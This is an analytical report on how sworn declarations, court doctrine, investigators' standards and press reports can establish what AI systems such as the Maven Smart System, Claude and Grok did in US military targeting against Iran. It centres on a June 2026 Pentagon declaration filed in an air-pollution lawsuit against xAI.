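# How official and legal disclosures are used to establish what AI did in military targeting

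## How strikes are planned and where an AI model can enter

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in targeting, the process of choosing, checking, approving, striking and assessing targets. Outsiders rarely see this process, so most of what the public knows about AI's role in it comes from official and legal disclosures, such as sworn declarations, court records, official statements and contracts. Officials and lawyers wrote nearly all of these for purposes other than explaining the technology, so readers have to work out how much each one can establish.

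A declaration from June 2026 shows the difficulty. A declaration is a written statement of fact that a witness signs under penalty of perjury and a party files in a US court. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines at one of its data centres, and the Justice Department sided with xAI. Its witness was Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer at the US Department of Defense. According to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, a report by the news agency AFP published in Terra Daily, Stanley stated that the military's Maven software had "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The strikes were part of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in late February 2026. He also stated that xAI's language model, Grok, was already in use within the Maven programme.

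"Enabled" could describe a model that picked out the buildings, a model that shortened the reports about them, a map that showed officers their own aircraft, or the software that steered the bombs. Each of these would leave different evidence, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a strike is planned and carried out.

### One target through the cycle

The US armed forces plan strikes through a procedure called the joint targeting cycle. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual on the subject, divides the cycle into six phases, which staffs may repeat or run at the same time. The manual is older than the military's language models, and its account of the cycle doesn't include them. Where such a model could help must therefore be inferred mostly from the work people do in each phase.

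In an invented case, an enemy has fired missiles at merchant ships, and a drone operator reports two long trucks backing into an old cold store outside a port town.

The cycle starts with objectives. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, orders the staff to stop the attacks on shipping and gives guidance on which targets take priority, what evidence identifies a launcher and who may approve a strike. A language model could draft some of this or search older plans for similar material. Image-recognition models and weapon guidance software have no role yet.

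AI could do a great deal in the next stage, target development. An analyst nominates the cold store and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on one place. The folder contains the drone video, an intercepted phone call about "the long ones" and a report from an informant. The informant says that fish traders still rent half the building, but his handler notes that nobody has yet tested his reliability. An image-recognition model could mark the trucks in the video and search weeks of older footage for the same shapes. A language model could translate the call and summarize forty reports in half a page. Analysts already choose the aimpoints at this stage, the measured coordinates where a weapon should land, but guidance software is not yet involved.

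Before the cold store can go on a target list, a board must validate it by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. In an optional further check, called vetting, the intelligence agencies review whether the building is what the analyst thinks it is. The Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of mixed civilian and military use, because reviewing every target would overload the agencies. Whether anyone requests it for the cold store therefore depends on whether someone has noticed the fish traders. A clinic 150 metres away is on the no-strike list, which names the places that law or the rules of engagement protect. Once the cold store is validated, staff rank it with the other nominated targets, a ranking that software could also propose, and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions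 to run out.

In the third phase planners match weapons to targets. Specialists calculate how many weapons of which type would do the required damage, given the size, shape and hardness of the building, the height and angle of the attack, and a figure for the accuracy of the guidance software. They have long used computer models of munitions effects for this work, so it was fair to say that software recommended the bomb well before language models existed. A language model could now fetch the building data and set out the options in prose, and an image-recognition model could measure the roof or count the houses nearby.

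Trained and certified staff then estimate civilian harm. The commander considers their figure, but the Joint Chiefs rule out a decision made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" and require cases above a set threshold of concern to go to the defense secretary or the president. For the cold store, the estimate depends on the report from the informant, an untested source. An estimator who has read it will ask what time the traders arrive. If the half-page summary leaves the report out, an estimator who has only the summary may assume the building is empty.

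By the fourth phase, approval, the folder is far too long for a commander with hundreds of targets to consider. The Joint Chiefs expect this, so targeting staff condense each folder into a short brief, list several weapon options in order of effectiveness, and help prepare a briefing on the whole plan. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the draft list. A language model that drafts the brief, or software that ranks the options, takes over work that people have always done close to the commander's decision. Guidance software has no role in this phase, and image recognition supplies at most the pictures in the briefing. Once the commander has approved the plan, the staff issue tasking orders.

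The next stage is the strike, for which a squadron receives its order and plans the flight. During execution, somebody has to confirm the target's identity, check that it is at the location recorded in the folder, and ask whether hitting it still serves the objective. An image-recognition model could compare live video with stored pictures. A language model could reformat the order or flag a coordinate that differs between two documents. Weapon guidance software acts on the cold store only at this stage, and it does not need a language model to steer the bomb towards the coordinates that the crew or the planners loaded.

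The last phase is assessment. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike, judge whether the weapon worked, assess civilian harm and recommend a second strike if the first one failed. Image recognition could mark the collapsed roof, a language model could draft the report, and guidance data could show whether the bomb flew as planned. The Joint Chiefs want assessors to draw on material from all five earlier phases. That is sensible, but assessors can also inherit omissions from that material. If the brief never mentioned the fish traders, the assessor may have no reason to look for them in the rubble.

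The steps above describe deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance. If the trucks leave the cold store and drive off, the staff turn to dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence in which they find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about such a target before they strike it. In some cases, one aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out most of the sequence, and coordination takes much less time. Staff also have less time to open the folder, so what they see on the first screen probably affects their decision more.

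This distinction matters for interpreting Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or roughly one every three minutes. That rate alone cannot show that a machine chose the targets, because regional commands keep target databases and folders in peacetime. Some of the 2,000 targets, perhaps most, could have been in those folders long before February 2026. The rate also cannot show whether software sped up the choice of targets, the matching of weapons to them, or only the paperwork that turned an old list into orders.

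### Three roles, and where they run together

Software could fill three roles in a strike on the cold store. Aiming means directing a particular weapon onto a particular point, by guidance or fire control. Intelligence summarisation means condensing or searching reports, images and intercepts so an analyst can review them faster. Decision support means proposing, ranking or comparing targets, weapons or plans for a person who then decides.

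Press accounts of the Iran war place Anthropic's Claude in more than one of these roles. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as listing its uses as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Scientific American describes a narrower role, in which Claude summarises information for the department but "can't pull a trigger". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report relaying the BBC, likewise describes Claude sorting and analysing information. McNamee, relaying the Washington Post, describes real-time targeting and prioritising targets, which is decision support.

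None of these accounts describes Claude steering a weapon. Their descriptions of the other two roles may conflict less than they seem to, and both could be true of the same week. In McNamee's version, Maven, with Claude embedded in it, supplies the priorities, and other components of Maven could do the ranking.

A second reason for the overlap is that the roles are not sharply separated. Suppose the language model's half page on the cold store reads "probable missile storage, two launchers observed" and omits the traders. The model has left out the one fact that might have prompted vetting, raised the civilian harm estimate or moved the strike to three in the morning, even though its work would ordinarily be described as only summarising. The commander still makes the decision, but the summary has already narrowed what the commander considers.

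AI can also rank the options for a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the software has detected and compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank those assets. Because the user is free to choose a lower-ranked asset, the software still counts as decision support even if nobody ever does. That definition doesn't establish how often people depart from the software's advice, which has to be tested by experiment.

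The boundary of aiming is also unclear. If software proposes the aimpoint and a planner accepts it, the bomb goes to a spot that the software selected, even though the guidance system only followed coordinates. Some weapons aim by image recognition, matching pictures from their own sensors with a stored image. By contrast, "automated target recognition", a phrase common in writing about Maven, refers to models that label objects on an analyst's screen, although the name suggests a weapon that selects its own targets.

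Labels therefore do little to establish what an AI model did, and an investigator would learn more from records. Each role the model could have played would leave different records, provided someone kept them.

| Role | Traces it would leave | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence summarisation | Prompts, the documents that the model searched, its outputs, the model's name and version, the analyst's edits | Whether a doubt in the source material disappeared from the summary |
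| Decision support | Nomination records, the ranked list on the user's screen, the inputs behind the ranking, approval logs with names and times | Whether the person took the top option, and how long the choice lasted |
| Aiming | Loaded coordinates, guidance mode, software version, release and impact data | Whether the weapon hit the point that the planners gave it |

Any well-run campaign keeps several of these records, with or without AI. The Joint Chiefs' account of the cycle includes target folders, nominations, target lists and tasking orders. But the doctrine's list of inputs for assessing a strike does not include a model's prompts and outputs. An approval log can prove that an officer approved the cold store at 02:14, but only a record of which pages the officer opened could show whether the informant's report was among them.

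### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 with a fairly narrow job. The Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted software to go through the footage first. To illustrate the backlog, CSIS cites the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Google supplied early technology and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and has remained the main industry partner. By 2026, the imagery project had become a broader platform for intelligence and targeting (*Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*, 2026).

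"Maven" now refers both to Project Maven, a programme with many lines of work, including the image-recognition models, and to the Maven Smart System (MSS; "Maven Smart Systems" in the court filings), the software platform that Palantir built for combining intelligence and managing targets. On the MSS map, a yellow box shows an operator that an image-recognition model has labelled a vehicle. The operator can check the label, choose an aircraft, order the strike and watch the result. Before MSS, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had a version of MSS that used 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. CSIS draws on her book about Maven.

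Language models are a late addition to this arrangement and make up one layer of it. Palantir connects them through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and CSIS, which read unpublished Palantir documents, lists several tools that run on it. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of image detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action, which is decision support.

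The evidence for these functions is decent, but the evidence for what they achieve is weaker. Company documents and demonstrations can show that a tool exists, or at least that Palantir wants buyers to think so, without showing that anyone used it on a given night over Iran. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, and CSIS repeats the figures without saying how they were measured. A better-documented comparison comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people using MSS, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That result is striking, but it comes from exercises and reflects the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much a language model contributed.

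MSS is now so widely used that its presence in an operation reveals almost nothing about what AI did there, especially when a headquarters keeps its maps, intelligence and target lists in that one program. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command already used it. That month the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own long-term funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official, James Mazol, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System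 account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence for the Marines took effect in October.

Even if a language model took part, the phrase does not identify which one. CSIS, writing after the war in Iran had begun, names Claude as the model behind the language functions of MSS "to date". But *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, quotes a Marine colonel, Arlon Smith, who said on 20 March 2026 that his service would not use Claude within MSS. By then, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use. For a time, the model used in MSS may therefore have depended on the user's service branch.

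Which model was in use also depends on the date. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports a September briefing by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", and that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". He added that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, which implies that people had tried all three in the same system. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, likewise said in October that Claude had "already been replaced". Neither statement gives a date for the change, and without one nobody can match a model to a strike.

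The 2,000 strikes Stanley cites were part of a campaign that began when Claude was in MSS, but his declaration supports a company that sells Grok. Readers have already confused the two. AFP's account says Maven "enabled" the strikes, while a press passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the military version of Grok did. To connect a particular model with the cold store, an investigator would need to know the date, the unit, the tool used within MSS and the model that tool called at the time.

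### Models that only governments can use

The "Grok Gov Model" in Stanley's declaration is a government-only model, meaning a version of a commercial AI model that the supplier offers only to government users. Fortune (2025) reported that when xAI launched its government line in July 2025, it promised engineering support from staff with US security clearances. *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Justice Department was arguing that the Grok government model and the data centres behind it were crucial to national security.

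"Government-only" AI models can be used for unclassified work, and much of their use is routine. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that approved versions of Grok and ChatGPT arrived in August on GenAI.mil, a chat portal that the Pentagon intends for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Both met Impact Level 5, a security standard for sensitive but unclassified data. Officials expect people to use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with the work at OpenAI mentioned travel forms. MSS, by contrast, runs on classified networks, where far fewer models are available. A statement that "the military uses Grok" could therefore refer to office work on the portal or to targeting.

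The public version of a model may also not show how the government version behaves. A supplier can change the model's starting instructions, the requests it refuses and the documents it can search, and can train the model further. Two products named Grok might treat the same intelligence report quite differently or almost identically. Outside researchers cannot tell which, because they can test only the public one, and this makes any rules on who may inspect the government version more important. A sceptic could give an ordinary commercial model forty invented reports about a cold store and check whether its summary still mentions the fish traders, but only the supplier and its government customers can run that test on a government-only model.

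## How courts and investigators weigh official statements

Outsiders cannot test a government-only model, so they depend on what officials and suppliers say about it. Judges and international investigators often have to establish facts from the account of the side that controls the information, and they have developed rules for deciding how much of that account to believe. Although these rules were not written for AI, they fit disclosures about targeting rather well.

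### What stands behind a declaration

Witnesses in American lawsuits traditionally gave written evidence in an affidavit, which they swore before a notary or another official. Since 1976, federal law has also accepted a simpler form, the unsworn declaration. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a signed and dated declaration like Stanley's has the same force as an affidavit. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, confirms that a false declaration can lead to a perjury charge.

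The threat of a perjury charge probably worries government witnesses less than others, because the department that files their declarations in court would also have to prosecute them. Perjury is also a narrow offence. A prosecutor must show that the witness knew the statement was false, and in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads. An official who writes that software "enabled" a strike therefore runs little risk of prosecution if the software contributed in any way.

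The requirement of personal knowledge is a more useful safeguard. Federal Rule of Evidence 602 limits witnesses, other than experts, to what they saw or did themselves, not what others told them. Rule 56(c)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies the same principle to declarations for or against summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. It also requires declarants to set out facts that would be admissible as evidence and show they are competent to testify about them. Judges are less strict earlier in a case. When they have to decide quickly on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the lawsuit continues, they may consider hearsay, meaning a witness's report of what somebody else said.

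In the invented strike on the cold store, the analyst who read the model's half-page summary has personal knowledge of that summary, and the officer who approved the target has personal knowledge of what was on his own screen. A senior official in Washington knows about the strike only from briefings and databases. Such officials commonly declare that they rely on both personal knowledge and information received in the course of their duties. This is practical, since no head of an office can watch everything, but a reader cannot tell which statements rest on which basis unless the official marks them.

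Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a study by an online law and policy journal, describes a 2025 deportation case in which the government had to withdraw a sworn statement. An immigration official swore in a declaration that officers had asked a Guatemalan man, O.C.G., whether he feared being sent to Mexico, and that he had said no. O.C.G. swore that nobody had asked him. Faced with conflicting accounts, the judge declined in April to order his return. In May, hours before the official was due to answer questions under oath, the Justice Department withdrew the declaration and admitted that it could not identify any officer who had asked O.C.G. the question. The claim had come from a database entry. A figure such as 2,000 targets in 96 hours almost certainly reaches a senior official in a similar way. It may well be correct, but the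 official's signature makes it little more reliable than the database it came from.

### Questions from the other side

American courts rely on cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyers question a witness, to expose mistakes of this kind. A witness who submits a written declaration doesn't face those questions unless the judge holds a hearing or the lawyers take a deposition, which is recorded questioning under oath before trial. Many lawsuits end before either happens.

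The prospect of cross-examination can be informative by itself. In a 2025 lawsuit over mass firings of federal workers, Charles Ezell, the acting director of the government's personnel office, declared that his office had not directed the firings. Judge William Alsup ordered him to appear for cross-examination. According to Just Security, the government withdrew the declaration and refused to bring him to court. Alsup told its lawyer that the government was afraid to bring in witnesses because "cross-examination would reveal the truth".

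Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. When employees sued over the dismantling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, its chief operating officer, Adam Martinez, filed a declaration supporting the government's account that staff were still doing the work the law required. Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that his omissions made the declaration "highly misleading, if not intentionally false". She was able to reach that finding because the plaintiffs filed declarations from people who had heard Martinez speak, and the bureau's own records contradicted the government's account. Martinez then accepted in another declaration that the plaintiffs' facts were accurate.

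Official statements about military targeting are much less likely to be corrected in this way. The people who could contradict an official about the Maven Smart System hold security clearances, and the relevant records are mostly classified. The plaintiffs in the bureau's case exposed the omission almost at once, but an omission in a case about an air campaign could go undetected for decades. The fact that no one has contradicted a military declaration is therefore weak evidence that it is complete.

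### Deference and the presumption of regularity

Judges also trust the government more than they trust private parties, especially on military matters. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training because it harmed whales. Senior officers declared that the restrictions would damage the training, and the Supreme Court gave great deference to the Navy's professional judgement and ruled in its favour.

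The resemblance to a lawsuit over gas turbines is fairly close, but the court in *Winter* deferred to the military on how much the training mattered. That deference does not naturally extend to questions of historical fact, such as which program ranked a target. A judge who accepts that a system is vital to national security may also be able to rule without deciding what the system did.

Courts do not always defer to the government, even on security. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, several lower courts rejected the first Trump administration's security rationale for its travel ban, although the Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018. In 2025 a federal judge found the president's reasons for sending the National Guard to Portland "simply untethered to the facts".

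Under the presumption of regularity, the broader form of this trust, courts presume that officials have done their duties properly and given their real reasons, unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes courts as ordinarily trusting an agency's account of the process it followed, the record it relied on and the reasons for its decision. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) calls the presumption "an imprecise principle" whose contours the Supreme Court had never described.

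The presumption can lead judges to accept statements they doubt. In June 2025 Judge James Boasberg had to decide whether El Salvador or the United States was responsible for Venezuelans the US had sent to a Salvadoran prison. He accepted the US government's answer for the time being, despite its "incongruity" with public statements by officials of both countries, because the detainees did not yet have strong enough evidence against it. He added a reminder about perjury. His ruling rested on who had the burden of proof, so it does not confirm that the government's answer was true.

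Judges have set aside the presumption of regularity much more often since January 2025. Just Security counted over 35 cases by mid-September 2025 in which courts had expressed distrust of the federal government's information or representations, and over 60 by 20 November. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* puts the total at 90 as of March 2026. Using a narrower test, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticised Justice Department lawyers, and in July 2026 it reported more than 40 in which the judge explicitly referred to the presumption.

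Neither count gives the share of declarations that are false, because both leave out the declarations that no judge criticised, and there must be a great many of those. At least ten entries in the November edition of the study concern a sworn declaration or affidavit, but many of the rest concern lawyers' arguments, live testimony, or official reasons that judges considered a pretext. The study argues openly that the administration has forfeited the presumption, so the judges' own words deserve more weight than the totals.

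Judges appointed by presidents of both parties have criticized the government severely. Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, wrote in May 2026 that the presumption "no longer holds" for the Justice Department. Judge Christine O'Hearn, a Biden appointee in New Jersey, wrote that her court would no longer accept the government's statements of fact "unless they are made under oath by an individual with personal knowledge", which is in effect the rule that ordinarily applies to everyone else.

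The Justice Department rejects the criticism. Its spokesperson, Kiersten Pels, told ProPublica that the department stands behind the professionalism and good faith of its attorneys. She also noted that a chief judge had overruled an order by one of the sharpest critics, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui. The deference doctrine also has defenders outside the government. Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025) reports that Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the department, sees an urgent need to protect the doctrine.

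In *Trump v. Cook*, a Supreme Court case about the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, Solicitor General John Sauer argued that the justices had "consistently afforded the president the presumption of regularity" since the nineteenth century. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that judges owe the government deference but need not be more naive than ordinary citizens. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* treats this as a clear signal to lower courts. The same journal's article on the presumption's erosion is more cautious, noting that the Court has not ruled explicitly on the presumption since January 2025 and has repeatedly granted the administration temporary relief.

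Most of these disputes concern immigration, federal jobs and funding, so they are only indirect evidence about Pentagon witnesses who describe software. I would not infer from them that a given military declaration is false, but they make it hard to argue that a statement must be reliable because the government filed it in court.

### Admissions and repeated reports

International judges have faced a problem closer to that of establishing what AI did in targeting. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the mining of its harbours and American support for the contra rebels. The US withdrew from the proceedings, so the judges had to reconstruct covert operations from press reports, public statements and a handful of witnesses. The 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, sets out how they did this.

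In paragraph 64 the judges gave particular weight to statements by high-ranking officials that acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state, and said these may amount to a form of admission. This is the principle of the statement against interest, which treats a statement as more believable when it harms the position of the person or state making it, but gives no extra weight to a claim that favours the speaker's state.

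Nicaragua argued that the US had admitted everything it alleged by claiming to act in collective self-defence. The International Court of Justice disagreed, because the US had never listed the measures it was defending. The court held that the plea showed only that some of the activities were attributable to the US.

Nine days after an attack on oil tanks at the port of Corinto, a reporter asked President Reagan about the role of the CIA. He defended covert action in general and declined to comment on specific operations. The judges read this, in its context, as an admission that the US "had something to do with" the attack, but not that American personnel had directly taken part. They also held that an American diplomat's admission of reconnaissance flights, made in March 1982, covered only the period up to then. They accepted the claim that flights had continued after that because later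 aerial photographs, published by the US itself, supported it.

The same reasoning applies to AI. An official who acknowledges that a language model was in use during a campaign has admitted that the model had some connection to the campaign. That doesn't establish that the model was used in a particular strike, or in a month when the military may have been using a different model.

The judges also did not automatically believe official denials. Reagan said in a television interview that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines, which he called "homemade", but the judges found that he had authorised a US agency to lay them. The material before them included an announcement in the US Senate that the CIA director had told a Senate committee that the president had approved the mining.

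In paragraphs 62 and 63, the judges treated press reports as material that could corroborate a fact but not prove it alone, though wide and consistent coverage could show that a fact was public knowledge. They warned that widespread reports may derive from a single source, in which case they have no more value than that source. They applied similar caution to Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, who stated in an affidavit that CIA-controlled operatives had carried out several of the attacks. The judges considered his evidence on this point probably hearsay, because he had not taken part and newspapers had already published the same allegations.

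Coverage of AI in the Iran war needs the same check, since several accounts of Claude's role only repeat what other outlets reported. Ten articles may contain only two pieces of original reporting, and both may rely on the same anonymous official.

The same court developed these rules in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), in which the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invasion and plunder. The judges said they would treat with caution any material that a party had specially prepared for the case or that came from a single source. They preferred evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge. They also gave special attention to testimony from people involved in the events whom experienced judges had cross-examined, as a Ugandan commission of inquiry had done. By these criteria, a Pentagon declaration written for a lawsuit ranks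 below an approval log from the night of the strike, even if a far more senior person signs the declaration.

### Standards for investigators

UN commissions of inquiry usually have no power to compel witnesses, and the states they investigate often refuse them entry. Most therefore use "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard of proof than courts use. The UN commission on North Korea, which reported in 2014, considered this standard met when a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that an event had happened.

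A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and an American civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. Lawyers generally place "reasonable grounds" below both standards. A commission that reports reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system contributed to an unlawful strike has given a good reason to investigate further, but it has not found that the system caused the strike. Headline writers can easily miss this difference.

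The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations (2020) for investigators who gather evidence online. It covers material that any member of the public can observe, request or buy. For AI in targeting, that includes contract notices, budget documents, company demonstrations and videos of strikes.

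Under the protocol, investigators should save an item together with its web address, the time of collection and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. They then examine the source, the technical data in the file and the content. To check the source, they look at who first published the item and why, which can reveal that several posts copy one original. To check the content, they compare what the item shows with other evidence, such as satellite images of the same street.

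Investigators need to preserve web pages because companies and ministries edit them. If a supplier removes the word "targeting" from a product page, a saved copy with a hash can show what the page contained on a given day. But proving that a record is authentic doesn't prove that what it says is true. An investigator might prove that a video of Maven ranking aircraft came from Palantir and was unaltered, and still not know whether an officer used that function during the campaign against Iran.

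### What a speaker's interest does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why the speaker's interest matters so much. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates about a real campaign.

Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a language model was central to a set of strikes, where "central" means that its output largely decided which targets reached the commander. The model's supplier then announces that it was central. Suppliers like to make such claims, so the reader judges that the company would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were not. The revised probability is the share of cases with such an announcement in which the claim is true:

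(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

The announcement has moved the reader by nine percentage points. Now suppose instead that the supplier is defending itself in a lawsuit over a mistaken strike and concedes that its model was central. It might well have avoided this even if it were true, so the probability of the concession is only 0.6 in that case. It would hardly ever concede the point falsely, so the other figure is 0.05:

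(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.215 ≈ 84%

The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how many times more likely it is to be made if the claim is true than if it is false. That ratio is 1.5 for the announcement and 12 for the concession. Even when the claim is true, the concession is less likely than the announcement, but it is much stronger evidence because it is so rarely made when the claim is false.

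The formula also supports the international judges' warning about repeated reports. A reader who treats five newspapers' reports of the supplier's announcement as independent sources would raise the probability to about 76%, but it should stay at 39% if all five copied one press release.

The method's weakness is that someone has to judge the speaker's interest, and people often have more than one. An officer who blames a language model for a bad strike appears to be making a damaging admission about the military's software, but he may also be protecting himself or a colleague who approved the target. If that motive raises the probability of a false admission from 0.05 to 0.2, the result falls from 84% to 56%. Similarly, an official who confirms that the military uses a controversial model may regard the confirmation as a boast.

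### Five questions for any disclosure

The rules of the courts and the investigators reduce to five questions that a reader can ask about any disclosure on AI in targeting.

1. Who speaks? An operator, a senior official, a government lawyer and a supplier's spokesperson have access to different facts, and only some of them face a penalty for a false statement.
2. From what knowledge? The speaker may have watched the system at work, read a figure in a database or heard about it in a briefing. It also matters whether the speaker's knowledge covers the date and the unit in question.
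3. With what interest? A claim that helps the speaker win a lawsuit, a contract or an argument deserves less weight than one that damages the speaker, provided that the damage is real.
4. Tested by whom? Opposing lawyers, a judge, an inspector or a reporter with separate sources may have checked the statement. Other outlets that only repeated it have not.
5. About which step of targeting? Software can summarise reports, rank options, aim a weapon or draft the assessment afterwards. Even an honest, well-informed and thoroughly tested statement about one of these steps leaves the others open.

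## The sworn declaration on Grok and the strikes on Iran

Stanley signed his declaration on 15 June 2026 for a lawsuit about air pollution. He had to show that Grok mattered to the military, which did not require him to explain what Grok did with any target.

The lawsuit concerns gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which supply electricity to Colossus I and II, two data centres that run Grok. On 14 April the NAACP and its Mississippi chapter filed a citizen suit against xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue alleged polluters. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reports that the complaint covered 27 turbines, which the plaintiffs said could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that the turbines needed no permit. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’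 Data Center* reports the NAACP's reply that the state has no authority to exempt them. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued.

None of this involved the armed forces, but the Clean Air Act also lets the federal government join a citizen suit at any time, and in May the Justice Department told the court that it might. On 15 June, the deadline set by the court, the department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), in which it asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to have the entire case dismissed. It attached Stanley's declaration, dated the same day, and a letter from Mississippi's governor about the state's economy.

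The department's lawyers argued that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, and that a private group therefore cannot pursue fines payable to the US Treasury if the government objects. Stanley gave a reason for the objection, which was that the military uses Grok and the turbines power the data centres that support it.

### The quoted paragraphs

The Justice Department posted the declaration as a scanned image, and most people who discuss it seem to know it through quotations. The lawyers' memorandum quotes paragraphs 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and reporters have quoted several other sentences.

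In paragraph 4, Stanley described Grok as one of four proprietary models that can support national security applications, and as one of "just three" suitable for mission-critical operations on Secret and Top-Secret networks. Both statements are about Grok's suitability, so neither records its use. They also imply that the Pentagon had two other models for its most sensitive work, so it is less clear why trouble at one supplier would be so damaging. The lawyers themselves cited a presidential memorandum of 5 June that criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

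In paragraph 5, Stanley wrote that the department relies on the Grok Gov Model, which has features "found in no other frontier AI model". The lawyers followed this with "for example" and an account of the strikes on Iran. But hitting many targets quickly is a result, and they did not identify the feature that produced it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also quotes Stanley as writing that the department "relies on derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. The plural suggests that the Grok Gov Model may be a family of models, in which case an investigator could not tell from its full name alone which version a unit used.

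Paragraph 6 contains the sentence that made the news, about what "enabled U.S. forces to deploy" more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Stanley called this a testament to "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model". Versions of the sentence differ on what enabled the strikes.

In paragraph 8, Stanley used the phrase "a matter of paramount national security". The lawyers applied it to Grok's continued operation and availability, but Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, a repost from the Russian state outlet RT, applies it to the data centres. RT also reports that Stanley likened the data centres to munitions plants in a future war. RT is a hostile outlet and was paraphrasing him, but the comparison is consistent with Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk’s Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran*, which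 quotes him as writing that the Mississippi site and others could provide a "critical surge" of capacity in a conflict. Much of his argument was apparently about keeping industrial capacity in reserve for the next war.

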